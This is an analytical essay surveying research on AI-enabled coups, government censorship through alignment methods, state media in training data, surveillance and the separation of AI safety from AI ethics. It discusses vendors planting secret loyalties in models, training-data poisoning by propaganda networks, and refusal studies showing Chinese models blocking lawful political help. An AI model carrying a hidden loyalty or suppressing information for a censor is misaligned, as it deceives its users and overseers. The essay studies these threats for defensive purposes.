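If several companies have equally good AI, none of them can easily overpower the others. Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater when one company is far ahead. Open-weight models now catch up after a short delay, which suggests that the followers are fairly close behind the leader.

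Forethought gives three reasons why leading AI development might not stay spread across several companies. Training the largest models is becoming so expensive that fewer companies can afford it. The first company to automate AI research could get far ahead of the others, and a government could merge the leading companies into a single project for security reasons. None of these is certain, and 80,000 Hours points out that automated research may speed up progress less than people expect.

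Competition also protects against only some of the dangers. It limits what one company can do to its rivals, but it doesn't stop a chief executive from taking full control of that company. It also doesn't help a ministry that has already bought a secretly loyal model, unless the ministry uses models from other suppliers to check it. Competition may make matters worse by giving managers a reason to drop safeguards that slow their engineers.

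Power could stay distributed for other reasons. AI might never become good enough at persuasion or research to give anyone a decisive advantage. Voters, courts, journalists and powerful people who stood to lose from a takeover would resist it if they saw it coming. Plotters might hesitate to use AI that could turn against them. 80,000 Hours considers all of this possible but still finds the risk high enough to be very concerning. It gives no figure for the probability, which makes the judgement hard to check. Even someone who thought a coup quite unlikely, though, could reasonably want more than a few dozen people to study how to prevent one.

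### Could working on it make things worse?

Publicity about AI-enabled coups might give ambitious people the idea of attempting one. It might also lead people to try to seize power because they expect others to do so first. And a measure that restrains one group can strengthen another. Closer government supervision of AI companies, for example, would make a coup by a company harder but could make one by government officials easier.

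Because of these dangers, 80,000 Hours advises most people, for now, to keep the problem in mind instead of working on it directly. The small number of researchers is therefore partly due to caution, not just neglect. 80,000 Hours does encourage well-placed people to work on the problem, and suggests they choose projects that would be of little use to a plotter. Better audits and more openness about what companies' models can do fit that description. Detailed accounts of how a coup might unfold, such as those in *AI-Enabled Coups*, are riskier.

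## The case that governments are a neglected threat

A company that abuses its models may have to answer to a regulator or a court, but a government can write the rules that the regulator enforces and order every AI company in the country to obey them. Because a government already holds power, it can do serious harm with AI without staging a coup.

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) argues that alignment research helps such governments. Alignment methods work equally well no matter who chooses the values. A method that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from explaining what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Progress in alignment therefore also improves tools for censorship, which withholds information, and manipulation, which distorts it.

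All alignment suppresses something, so Ball and Hackemann need a way to recognise abuse. They count a use of alignment as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision. This definition also covers companies, and Grok is one of their examples. Governments usually can't build leading models themselves, so they work through the companies that can.

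### Where a censor can intervene

Developers can control what a model says by filtering its training data, by training it further on preferences or written rules, or by adding controls when people use it. Ball and Hackemann compare what each of these would demand of a censor:

| | Filtering training data | Training on preferences or rules | Controls at the time of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The whole training process | The model's weights | The running service |
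| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

Filtering removes web pages from a model's training data, selecting them by keyword, by web address or with another model that judges their content. The trained model can't repeat a fact that was missing from that data unless someone supplies it later. But changing the data means training the model again from the beginning, which few organisations can afford.

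Next, developers train the model on preferences. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. A censor could choose people whose opinions it approves of to compare the answers. Some developers use written principles instead, in which case the censor would only have to edit the principles. The effects stay in the model wherever it is used, although further training can remove them.

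Controls applied when a model is used include system prompts and filters that check each answer. They are inexpensive and quick to change, but they don't remove knowledge from the model. Ball and Hackemann cite journalists who saw the Chinese model Yi-large replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek on 646 sensitive topics, records a similar case, in which the service returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

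The dual-use argument is weakest for the crudest of these controls. A list of forbidden words doesn't depend on alignment research, and censors used such lists long before chatbots existed. The argument is stronger when a government wants a model that discusses politics fluently but always gives the approved opinion.

### What China requires

China's 2023 rules on generative AI are the clearest example of a government dictating how models behave. They require services to uphold "core socialist values", and they ban content that incites people to overturn the socialist system or harms the nation's image. Companies must register many services before launch. By November 2025, they had registered 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

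Officials from China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also put questions to the models themselves. *Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024) reported that the companies under review included ByteDance and Alibaba. Companies must remove problematic material from their training data and update databases of sensitive keywords weekly, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*.

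Ball and Hackemann report that China's regulator has companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are safe. Companies also need 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. These numbers come from a 2024 Wall Street Journal article. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a Chinese standard that sets a much lower official minimum of 2,000 test questions. Both could be right, since a company that wants to pass may prepare far more than the minimum, but the larger numbers are less certain.

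Ball and Hackemann treat the list of prompts to refuse as evidence that China uses further training. The rules only partly support this. A translation by Georgetown's CSET calls the list a "test question bank", and a company could pass such a test either by retraining its model or by putting a filter in front of it.

The regulator limits how often models can refuse, however. According to Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?*, a model must refuse fewer than 5 per cent of the questions in an official test. A company therefore can't satisfy the regulator just by using a keyword filter to block all political questions, because its model has to give acceptable answers.

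### Do the models behave as the rules demand?

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of them, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent. The Chinese models' rates can exceed the regulator's 5 per cent limit because Pan and Xu chose many subjects that the government is known to suppress.

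Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. But the Chinese and American models had overlapping rates of completely inaccurate answers. The rate was about 8 per cent for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, 22 per cent for DeepSeek, and 6 to 10 per cent for the American models.

The refusals could have causes other than the rules. After decades of censorship, for example, Chinese text contains little about protests, so a model trained on it may lack information about them. But the language of the question mattered much less than the model's country of origin, and the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, which refused least, was also the only Chinese model released before the rules took effect. Its academic origins might explain the difference, though,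 and Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that the rules caused the refusals.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used a more precise test. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the names. Kimi, a Chinese model, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused when the cities were Chinese. The table shows how often the models refused in English:

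| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Changing the name of a city adds about 62 percentage points to the refusal rate, which general caution can't explain. But the American models, which China doesn't regulate, also refused more often when the request concerned China. They may have learned this from their training data, or they may treat such requests as dangerous for the person asking. So such a gap doesn't prove that a government ordered the refusals, though the gap is nearly three times as large for Chinese models.

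The Chinese models also refused 60 per cent of requests for help with organising people, compared with 33 per cent of requests for help with expressing opinions. They even refused 54 per cent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could mobilise people.

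The models often failed to apply this distinction between complaint and mobilisation. They refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify such requests instead of helping with them, three of the four Chinese models correctly recognised 95 per cent as harmless in this respect.

Alignment research often aims to make a model act on distinctions it can already draw. For example, developers try to stop chatbots from refusing innocent questions about chemistry. The same progress would let a censor allow complaints and block only attempts to organise, and fewer people would notice the censorship. This example supports the dual-use argument better than most of Ball and Hackemann's own, because censors can't yet do this well and better alignment would help them do it.

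### What refusal rates miss

A model can withhold help without refusing. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 23 per cent of answers in Chinese and 2 per cent of those in English were evasive, for instance sending the user to official channels. In Chinese, the rates of outright refusal for requests about China and requests about a foreign democracy differed by only about 20 percentage points. The gap is wider when evasions are also counted as failures to help, but still smaller than in English.

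Other models give different answers in different languages. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-Z1 answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English, but refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong when they were asked in Chinese. Qwen and DeepSeek mostly answered the questions in Chinese with propaganda, which a test that only counts refusals would score as helpful.

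Some results point the other way. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that Llama 3.1, an American model, also refused harmless political requests, and that the country a request concerned made no difference to refusals. The study took its prompts from several existing collections of controversial or censored content, so differences between the prompts could have hidden an effect of the country. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the names, but their comparison of Chinese and American models on political requests and equally harmful non-political ones was inconclusive. The gap between the two groups of models was 18 points larger for political requests, but shuffling the countries among the eight models would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time.

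There is less evidence about other governments. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT had very high refusal rates when asked in Russian about political figures, although some apparent refusals only meant that a model didn't know the person. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared how 19 models described 3,991 political figures and found differences between regions, but also between American companies, so a political slant alone is poor evidence of government control.

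### Influence without an order

A government can also affect models that it doesn't regulate, because companies train them on text from the web, which includes state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched CulturaX, a public collection of training data, for articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. It found matching passages in 3.1 million of the Chinese documents (1.64 per cent), about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was 24 per cent.

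Waight and colleagues trained an open-weight Llama model on additional scripted Chinese news articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other Chinese news and ordinary Chinese web pages had weaker effects in the same direction, so the scripting itself seems to matter. In a separate blinded test of commercial models, nine human judges rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China than the English one in 75 per cent of comparisons.

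The pattern may extend well beyond China. Across 37 countries, models answering in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. This is a correlation, and Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been unintentional. Smaller languages may be more exposed to state media because they have less text from other sources. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up 17.8 per cent of the web data in Uyghur.

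Some governments may now be deliberately trying to influence models through their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a pro-Russian network that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training data rather than to attract readers. TildeOpen's developers responded by filtering Russian state propaganda out of their own data, partly by excluding websites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. They used the same method as a Chinese censor and relied partly on a government's list, but most Europeans would consider their purpose defensive.

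Blocking known government and news sites is unlikely to be enough. It would miss most of the copied text in the Chinese data, where only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from those sites.

Work on this problem belongs with defences against misuse because the state is an outsider in this case, even though it has the same aim as a state that gives orders to its own companies.

### Surveillance

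In surveillance, the government is the user. Secret police have always had more messages than people to read them, and language models could remove that limit.

Liu and colleagues' classification test gives some idea of how well language models might monitor messages for a government. In one version of the test, which asked how far each request involved organising other people, DeepSeek and Qwen agreed with the researchers on all 187 items. A police force looking for the start of a protest would want much the same information. However, the researchers wrote these texts to be clear, and real messages contain jokes, slang and code words. Even a 1 per cent error rate would produce 100,000 mistakes in ten million messages. That many mistakes might make the system useless for fair policing, but a government willing to question innocent people could still use it.

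Refusals can protect citizens from their governments. Liu and colleagues also used 96 requests from the political scientist Andrew Hall's Dictatorship Eval, which tests whether models will help with such things as election manipulation, persecution and building a surveillance state. Most people would want a model trained to refuse to help the secret police. But similar training can instead make it refuse to help people petition their government, and a government with its own copy of the weights can remove the refusals it dislikes.

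### Military use

Much of the concern about military AI involves governments that fear each other. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race between the United States and China would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Governments might eventually let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several have given assurances that they won't, but the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions, and a state falling behind might be tempted to do the same.

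AI could also make the balance of power harder to judge. Spies can count missiles, but they can't easily tell how good an enemy's software is, so both sides might expect to win a war. Each might also fear that the other's AI would soon find its submarines or block its missiles. Some analysts think countermeasures would defeat such attempts, but Rendall and colleagues point out that even a mistaken fear of attack could lead a state to strike first.

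These dangers are serious, but most of them are not state threats as defined here, because neither government intends the disaster. An accidental war between two frightened states is a structural risk. Losing control of an AI built in haste, the third danger Rendall and colleagues describe, is model misbehaviour that competition between governments makes more likely. Not all military research therefore counts as research on governments as deliberate wrongdoers. A ruler who ordered autonomous weapons to fire on protesters would clearly be a state threat, and research on military use overlaps here with research on coups.

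### Bans, courts and companies that refuse

Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that governments don't need alignment methods to censor AI, because they can ban a model, as China did when it began blocking ChatGPT in 2023.

The objection is right that holding back alignment research wouldn't end censorship, because governments could still ban models. But a government that also wants the economic benefits of AI needs models that people can use at work and that avoid forbidden subjects. China has therefore combined its bans with rules for domestic models. Alignment methods make this compromise easier, and governments can use them to shape what people believe as well as what they can look up.

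Another objection is that courts and constitutions restrain democratic governments. Ball and Hackemann only partly accept this, because the protection depends on the rule of law and on officials with the technical ability to check a model. They think the US constitution would probably stop the government from ordering companies to censor their models, but that it might also protect a company that chose to manipulate its own models.

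A government can pressure a company without issuing an order that a court could overturn. Ball and Hackemann mention the Trump administration's efforts to get companies to remove instructions about diversity from their models. The export controls on two Anthropic models, whatever the reason for them, also show how much a company can lose by displeasing a government. An American company can still sue, complain publicly or refuse to sell, so courts reduce the risk considerably, although they help least where the risk is greatest.

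Chinese companies have much less room to refuse, because the regulator can fine them or shut them down. Pan and Xu quote the regulator's account of a 2025 campaign, during which BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and the security company 360 improved its blocking of political content.

Foreign companies may also comply with a government's demands to reach a large market, as Google once did when it censored its search results in China. Ball and Hackemann fear that AI companies could go further and apply the strictest country's rules to users everywhere, to avoid the cost of separate versions. The American models' low refusal rates in Pan and Xu's study suggest that this hadn't happened. But those models weren't available in China, so their makers had little reason to comply.

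Ball and Hackemann want developers to disclose how they align their models, customers to have a choice of suppliers, and researchers to consider how a government might use their methods. They reject the more drastic conclusion that someone might draw from their argument, that alignment research should stop. On that view, jailbreaks are a safeguard because they let citizens get round a censored model, much as private networks let them get round a censored internet. Ball and Hackemann object that criminals could use the same methods and that unaligned agents could do great harm by themselves.

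### Can state institutes study the state?

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes. Their technical staff and official backing could help them study abuse by governments, but each institute is part of a government or depends on one.

According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Chinese government backs the country's institute mainly to take part in international discussions, while its more immediate priority is economic growth. In the United States, the administration has renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and emphasises opportunity over safety. Neither government's priorities give institute staff much encouragement to investigate their own country's police or army.

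Official definitions of "safety" can also leave out threats from governments. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the Chinese standards committee TC260, lists more than 30 risks. Many would be familiar in any country, such as biased algorithms and leaks of personal data, but it also gives guidance on answering questions about China's political system. A model can count as safer under such rules because it gives the approved answers, and an institute that tested models against those rules would be helping to enforce censorship.

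State bodies do study other governments. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, for example, examines Chinese AI and how it could change the way people get information. This work is useful, and a democratic government can publish it with little political risk. Research on what that government's own ministries buy is more likely to come from universities, courts, auditors or journalists.

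### How strong is the claim of neglect?

Ball and Hackemann say that the intended harms of alignment methods have received "far less attention" than the unintended ones, such as models that reflect the opinions of only some groups. This is an informed impression, since they don't count papers. The conference classifications can't be used to confirm it because they have no category for state threats.

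The claim is also narrower than it first appears. Ball and Hackemann cite several earlier studies of censorship in particular models or regions, but they found a lack of work that treated these cases as a general problem with alignment methods. Such work may well be rare, even if papers on Chinese censorship are not.

Existing measurements mostly test what a chatbot tells a citizen, and concentrate on China. Ball and Hackemann want standard tests of suppression and political bias that cover many countries and don't depend on the developer's cooperation. Liu and colleagues' method would work well for this, since a researcher could replace Beijing with Moscow, Tehran or Washington and ask the same questions. Testing what governments do with models on their own computers would be much harder, because outsiders don't have access to those systems.

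## The view that the missing research exists outside the field called AI safety

Many researchers in AI ethics, law, surveillance studies and political science already study harm by companies and governments, though they often don't call it AI safety. If their work counts as AI safety research, the apparent neglect of threats from developers and states comes largely from where people draw the line around the field. Safety researchers would then need to read more widely before concluding that nobody has studied a problem.

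Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected ethics papers from two AI ethics conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society). These papers include a 2023 audit of police face recognition and a 2025 study of compulsory immigration surveillance in the United States. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022), a literature review, describes how companies and governments can collect data intrusively when the public has no choice but to use their services. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compares Big Tech with Big Tobacco and counts the computer science academics who have taken money from large technology companies or worked for them.

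### A definition based on harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue for a broader definition of the field, one that counts a research project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Research on surveillance, biased algorithms and private concentrations of power would then belong to the field as much as research on misalignment does.

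They think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked but don't follow it in practice. Some researchers define the field by catastrophes that future systems might cause. Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, which looks for hazards in a system, estimates how likely they are and tries to reduce them.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge each definition by whether it explains why the field's main research belongs together and helps reduce harm. They argue that the catastrophe definition fails to explain the field because most technical work tests present-day models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. For example, a model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing both. The engineering definition leaves out proposals to license AI developers and philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would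 seek power.

They imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the definitions, and compare how much each would reduce harm. The community that funds whatever reduces harm most does best, because the other two rule out some useful projects in advance. It would still prioritise research on catastrophes if that research reduced harm most.

This comparison is less convincing than it looks, because it assumes that the winning community chooses well. Real funders can't easily rank an audit of police software against a method for detecting deceptive models, and a narrower field can build up expertise that a broad one might neglect. The argument does give safety researchers a good reason not to ignore a paper just because it appeared at FAccT. But changing the definition of AI safety only changes which papers count as safety research, and methods that nobody has developed would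 still be missing.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote two well-known definitions of AI safety as close to their own, one from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and one from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. They also overlook that both definitions cover only *unintended* behaviour, the restriction that matters most for developers and states. Like Google DeepMind's scheme, both therefore leave out a secret loyalty that a company plants on purpose.

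Even their definition leaves out some research on power. They accept that questions about power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. Suppose a company used AI to take over a city's government and then ran the buses better. A political philosopher could object that nobody had chosen the company to govern, without claiming that anyone was worse off. Their definition might exclude that objection from safety research, although it is central to the worry about developers.

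### What a search for "safety" finds

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) wanted to challenge the idea that AI safety is mainly about human extinction. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large databases of academic publications, up to 1 November 2023. To match the search, a paper had to mention AI or machine learning, use a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and contain a term related to a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment.

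The search produced 2,666 papers, and a second search that started from 11 influential papers added 117. After screening, 383 remained. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted them into eight types of risk, building on an earlier scheme from DeepMind. From most to least common, these were:

- noise and outliers, where corrupted or unusual data cause errors
- lack of monitoring, including systems whose workings people can't follow
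- system misspecification, such as wrong requirements or poor design choices
- lack of control enforcement, where an agent's goals differ from what people want
- unsafe exploration, where an agent does damage while learning by trial and error
- adversarial attacks, including poisoned training data
- non-stationary distributions, where conditions change over time
- undesirable behaviour, such as agents that tamper with their own rewards

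The few papers that directly discuss extinction are in the last and smallest group. The review therefore supports the claim that peer-reviewed safety research covers much more than extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the kind of work that engineers have long done on aircraft and medicines, and that presenting it this way would attract people who doubt predictions of extinction.

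None of the eight types lists a company or government as the source of harm. But the review can't show whether research on such harm exists, because its rules excluded much of it. A study of police cameras that discussed rights but never used "safe", "robust" or "align" would not have matched the search. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also removed papers that didn't express a clear need for safe AI algorithms or whose results applied only to one narrow use of AI. So a broad definition of safety can bring in hundreds of papers on reliability while leaving out most research on powerful institutions.

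### Accountability for today's systems

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the social effects of automated systems. They want to direct attention to imbalances of power between companies, governments and the people affected. They take long-term risks seriously, but think predictions of superintelligence have distorted the debate.

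Müller and Spielkamp criticise a kind of calculation common among longtermists, who think our effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. If an action has a 1 per cent chance of saving a trillion future lives, the calculation values it at ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. By this calculation, the action would outweigh any present violation of rights. Müller and Spielkamp object that the 1 per cent is a personal judgement about something unprecedented, unlike the odds of a coin toss, and that the calculation gives no weight to rights that shouldn't be traded for benefits elsewhere.

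They also think preventing extinction appears politically neutral because almost everyone agrees that extinction is bad. Questions about who should control AI divide people, so organisations that want broad support have a reason to avoid them. This is a plausible explanation of why safety researchers might prefer to study misaligned models.

But someone who shares Evan Hubinger's fears about the next decade can justify work on misalignment by the interests of people alive now, without appealing to future generations. Some longtermists also study abuses of power. Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups* and an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that includes AI-enabled autocracies among its "grand challenges". Müller and Spielkamp criticise the essay but acknowledge this inclusion in a footnote.

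Müller and Spielkamp are more convincing when they describe the work they want. AlgorithmWatch develops methods for assessing how a system might affect people's fundamental rights. It has also tested chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland, and found that the safeguards did not properly recognise regional candidates. Its journalists investigate subjects such as the working conditions of people who help train AI. Outsiders can do all of this without access to a model's weights. But most of these projects are designed to find harm that an institution causes openly or through neglect, and a company hiding a loyalty in its model would try to make sure such tests found nothing.

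### Who writes papers with whom

If the missing research is in another field, safety researchers may not know about it. *Mind the Gap!*, by Roytburg and Beck Miller, measures how separate AI safety and AI ethics are by looking at who writes papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including FAccT, AIES and the main machine-learning conferences. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

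Each paper's score was its safety keyword matches divided by all its keyword matches. A score of 1 counted as pure safety, a score of 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75 and count as mixed. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones.

Safety and ethics researchers tend to work separately. Roytburg and Miller looked at the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields, whereas random pairing between groups of this size would give roughly half.

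But 51 per cent of these authors were mixed, and it isn't clear how the calculation treats them. The published figures (83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics) fit together exactly if there are only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left the mixed authors out or assigned each of them to one side. Either choice would make the fields look more separate than they are. However, a single stray keyword is enough to classify an author as mixed, so some of these people may have worked almost entirely in one field.

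The study's most striking claim is that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields. The abstract attributes this to papers, but the figure in the results is for authors. It measures how many of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher pass through the best-connected people. Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two artificial ones:

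| Authors with the most connections | Real network | Safety and ethics labels shuffled | Co-authors rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

Shuffling the labels removes any real division between safety and ethics, but the top 5 per cent of authors still carry 86.4 per cent of the connections. Nearly all of this concentration therefore arises because a few researchers have many co-authors, which would happen in a network with no divide. The better evidence of separation is a real but fairly modest gap in how closely authors are linked, with 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected by chance.

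A co-authorship network can show which researchers work together and are therefore likely to share methods, but not what they read or whether their papers treat a company as a threat. An ethics researcher who follows every new interpretability paper but writes alone would appear isolated, while two strangers who signed the same large report would appear connected. The study also covers only computing conferences, so it leaves out articles in law and political science journals.

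For their 2026 study of 3,555 AI safety and AI ethics papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read nearly all the papers in full and judge how far each one engaged with the other field. About 75 per cent of ethics papers and 60 per cent of safety papers never referred to the other field. The model classed 95.4 per cent of all papers as disengaged, meaning they neither seriously discussed the other field's positions nor combined the two fields' concerns.

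The humans and the model at first agreed only moderately on these scores, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining the fields. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the humans read the model's reasons and revised some of their scores, so the two sets of scores were no longer fully independent. It is easier to judge whether a paper mentions the other field, and that result alone suggests that many safety researchers could have missed relevant work.

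### How much research on power the ethics conferences publish

Silva's classification, described earlier, can be used as a rough test of whether the missing research appears at ethics conferences. Only 1.2 per cent of its ethics papers were mainly about surveillance, policing or AI in the public sector, so research on government conduct is a small part of AI ethics too, at least at these conferences. The figure is probably an undercount, because a paper on racial bias in police software might be classified under fairness. The figure also excludes research on the power of companies.

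Research on fairness may have crowded out some of this work. *A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption* (2023) reports that an analysis of FAccT's first four years found quantitative fairness research was displacing discussion of AI policy and governance. Researchers can measure whether a lending algorithm treats two groups equally without asking whether the bank should have so much information about its customers.

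Participants in FAccT have also worried about companies' influence on the conference. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) quotes one who thought organisers should be more careful about giving key positions to researchers from large technology companies. It reports another view, that some questions are "difficult to ask within industrial research". These are individual opinions, but they suggest that moving a topic from safety to ethics wouldn't free it from company influence.

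The view is probably more accurate for law, surveillance studies and political science, which have their own journals and books. For example, Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite an article on privacy in the *Harvard Law Review Forum* and Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, a book about power and politics. Counts based on computing conferences miss this literature almost entirely, so they aren't evidence that scholars in general have neglected governments or companies.

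### From studying power to restraining it

Research outside AI safety helps most with visible harms and with institutions that courts can hold accountable. It helps much less against a developer or government that controls a capable model and wants to hide what it is doing.

Suppose a ministry is about to buy the records agent described earlier, and the vendor has given it a secret loyalty. Ethics researchers have developed several kinds of audit and documentation. A datasheet would describe the data used to train the agent, but the vendor would normally write it and could lie. A bias audit would compare how the agent treats different groups, so it would probably miss a loyalty that appears only when someone investigates the vendor's contracts.

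An assessment of the agent's effects on people's rights could be more useful. It might lead the ministry to keep copies of its records elsewhere or forbid the agent from deleting anything. Either measure would limit the damage even if nobody discovered the loyalty.

Legal research could help auditors obtain a company's real training data, which a dishonest company won't hand over voluntarily. A law could require companies to keep records, punish them for falsifying those records and protect employees who report violations. Technical auditors depend on such legal powers, and good laws may deter a company more than a better detection method would.

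Detecting a hidden loyalty still requires someone to examine the training data or the model. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, terms for backdoor attacks and most methods for examining a model's internal workings appear almost only in safety papers. Almost only the ethics papers discuss institutional transparency and public participation in decisions. So the people with the most relevant technical methods mostly publish separately from the people who study how to hold institutions to account.

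Only 59 papers seriously combine the two fields, and they don't close this gap. None of them deals with robustness and resistance to attack, compared with 20 per cent of the disengaged papers. Some discuss whether openly available models would reduce people's dependence on a few companies. A ministry that ran such a model on its own computers wouldn't have to worry about the vendor secretly changing it later, but any loyalty planted before the release would remain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that "technical answers are still missing" on how much central control over AI is justified.

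External auditing is a more promising area for safety and ethics researchers to work together, and safety researchers show more interest in it than one might expect. Among papers that combine the two fields, public oversight is a theme in 13 of the 38 safety papers but only one of the 21 ethics papers. These counts are small and leave out the many ethics papers on auditing that don't mention AI safety, so they don't show that ethics researchers care less about oversight.

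Legal research is most useful against a government when judges are independent and officials obey them. It can identify which court could stop an unlawful surveillance programme, or what evidence a citizen would need. If a government ignores its courts, social scientists can still document abuses and measure censorship from outside. Andrew Hall's Dictatorship Eval shows that political scientists can produce technical tests as well as descriptions. But a government can ignore an unfavourable test of a model it runs itself.

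80,000 Hours accepts that many people work on concentrated power, though few focus on how AI would drive it, and argues that the general work might not be enough. Existing checks and balances developed in societies that run on human labour. Governments now have a financial reason to keep citizens healthy and reasonably content, because citizens work and pay taxes. That reason would weaken if AI companies provided most government revenue. Elections might also be too infrequent to influence decisions if AI made events move much faster.

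All of this is speculative, and officials might protect citizens for other reasons. But it raises a question that general research on power can't answer without a better understanding of what AI will be able to do. A constitutional lawyer can explain which officials a president would need to rule illegally, but an AI researcher may be better placed to judge whether a model could replace them.

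## Why developers and governments receive little technical research

Few AI researchers seem to treat developers or governments as threats, although they have skills needed to study powerful institutions. Possible reasons include money, secrecy, habit and fear. Nobody has properly counted the papers, so the size of the gap is unknown. About a third of safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences deal with malicious users, so whatever keeps researchers from studying developers and governments can't apply equally to research on users.

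### Employers and funders

The researchers who classified papers from three conferences also searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for connections to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Google DeepMind staff wrote or co-wrote 107 papers, OpenAI staff 74 and Anthropic staff 51. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, was credited in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8.

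If researchers avoid subjects that would embarrass the people who pay them, papers with these links should rarely treat a company as a threat, and should do so less often than papers without them. Nobody has compared the two groups. But in 2026 only 150 of the 954 papers the team could retrieve (16 per cent) had a link to anyone on the list, which limits how much this explanation can account for.

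Unlinked papers make up 84 per cent of the total. If 5 per cent of them dealt with developers or governments, and none of the linked papers did, the overall share would be 4.2 per cent. Even complete avoidance by the linked researchers would therefore make little difference to the overall share, and it couldn't explain the choice of topics in the other 804 papers.

The 16 per cent is a lower bound because the team searched only for names on its list, and only in first-page affiliations and the first part of the acknowledgements. The team estimates that it missed about 10 per cent of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the figure by only one or two percentage points.

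A more serious problem is that the list may leave out much of the technology industry. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) examined all 1,898 papers from the 2020 NeurIPS conference and found that 39 per cent had at least one author from industry. If the same were true of safety papers today, and everyone with an industry co-author avoided the topic, the total could fall by up to 39 per cent. Most of the gap would still need another explanation.

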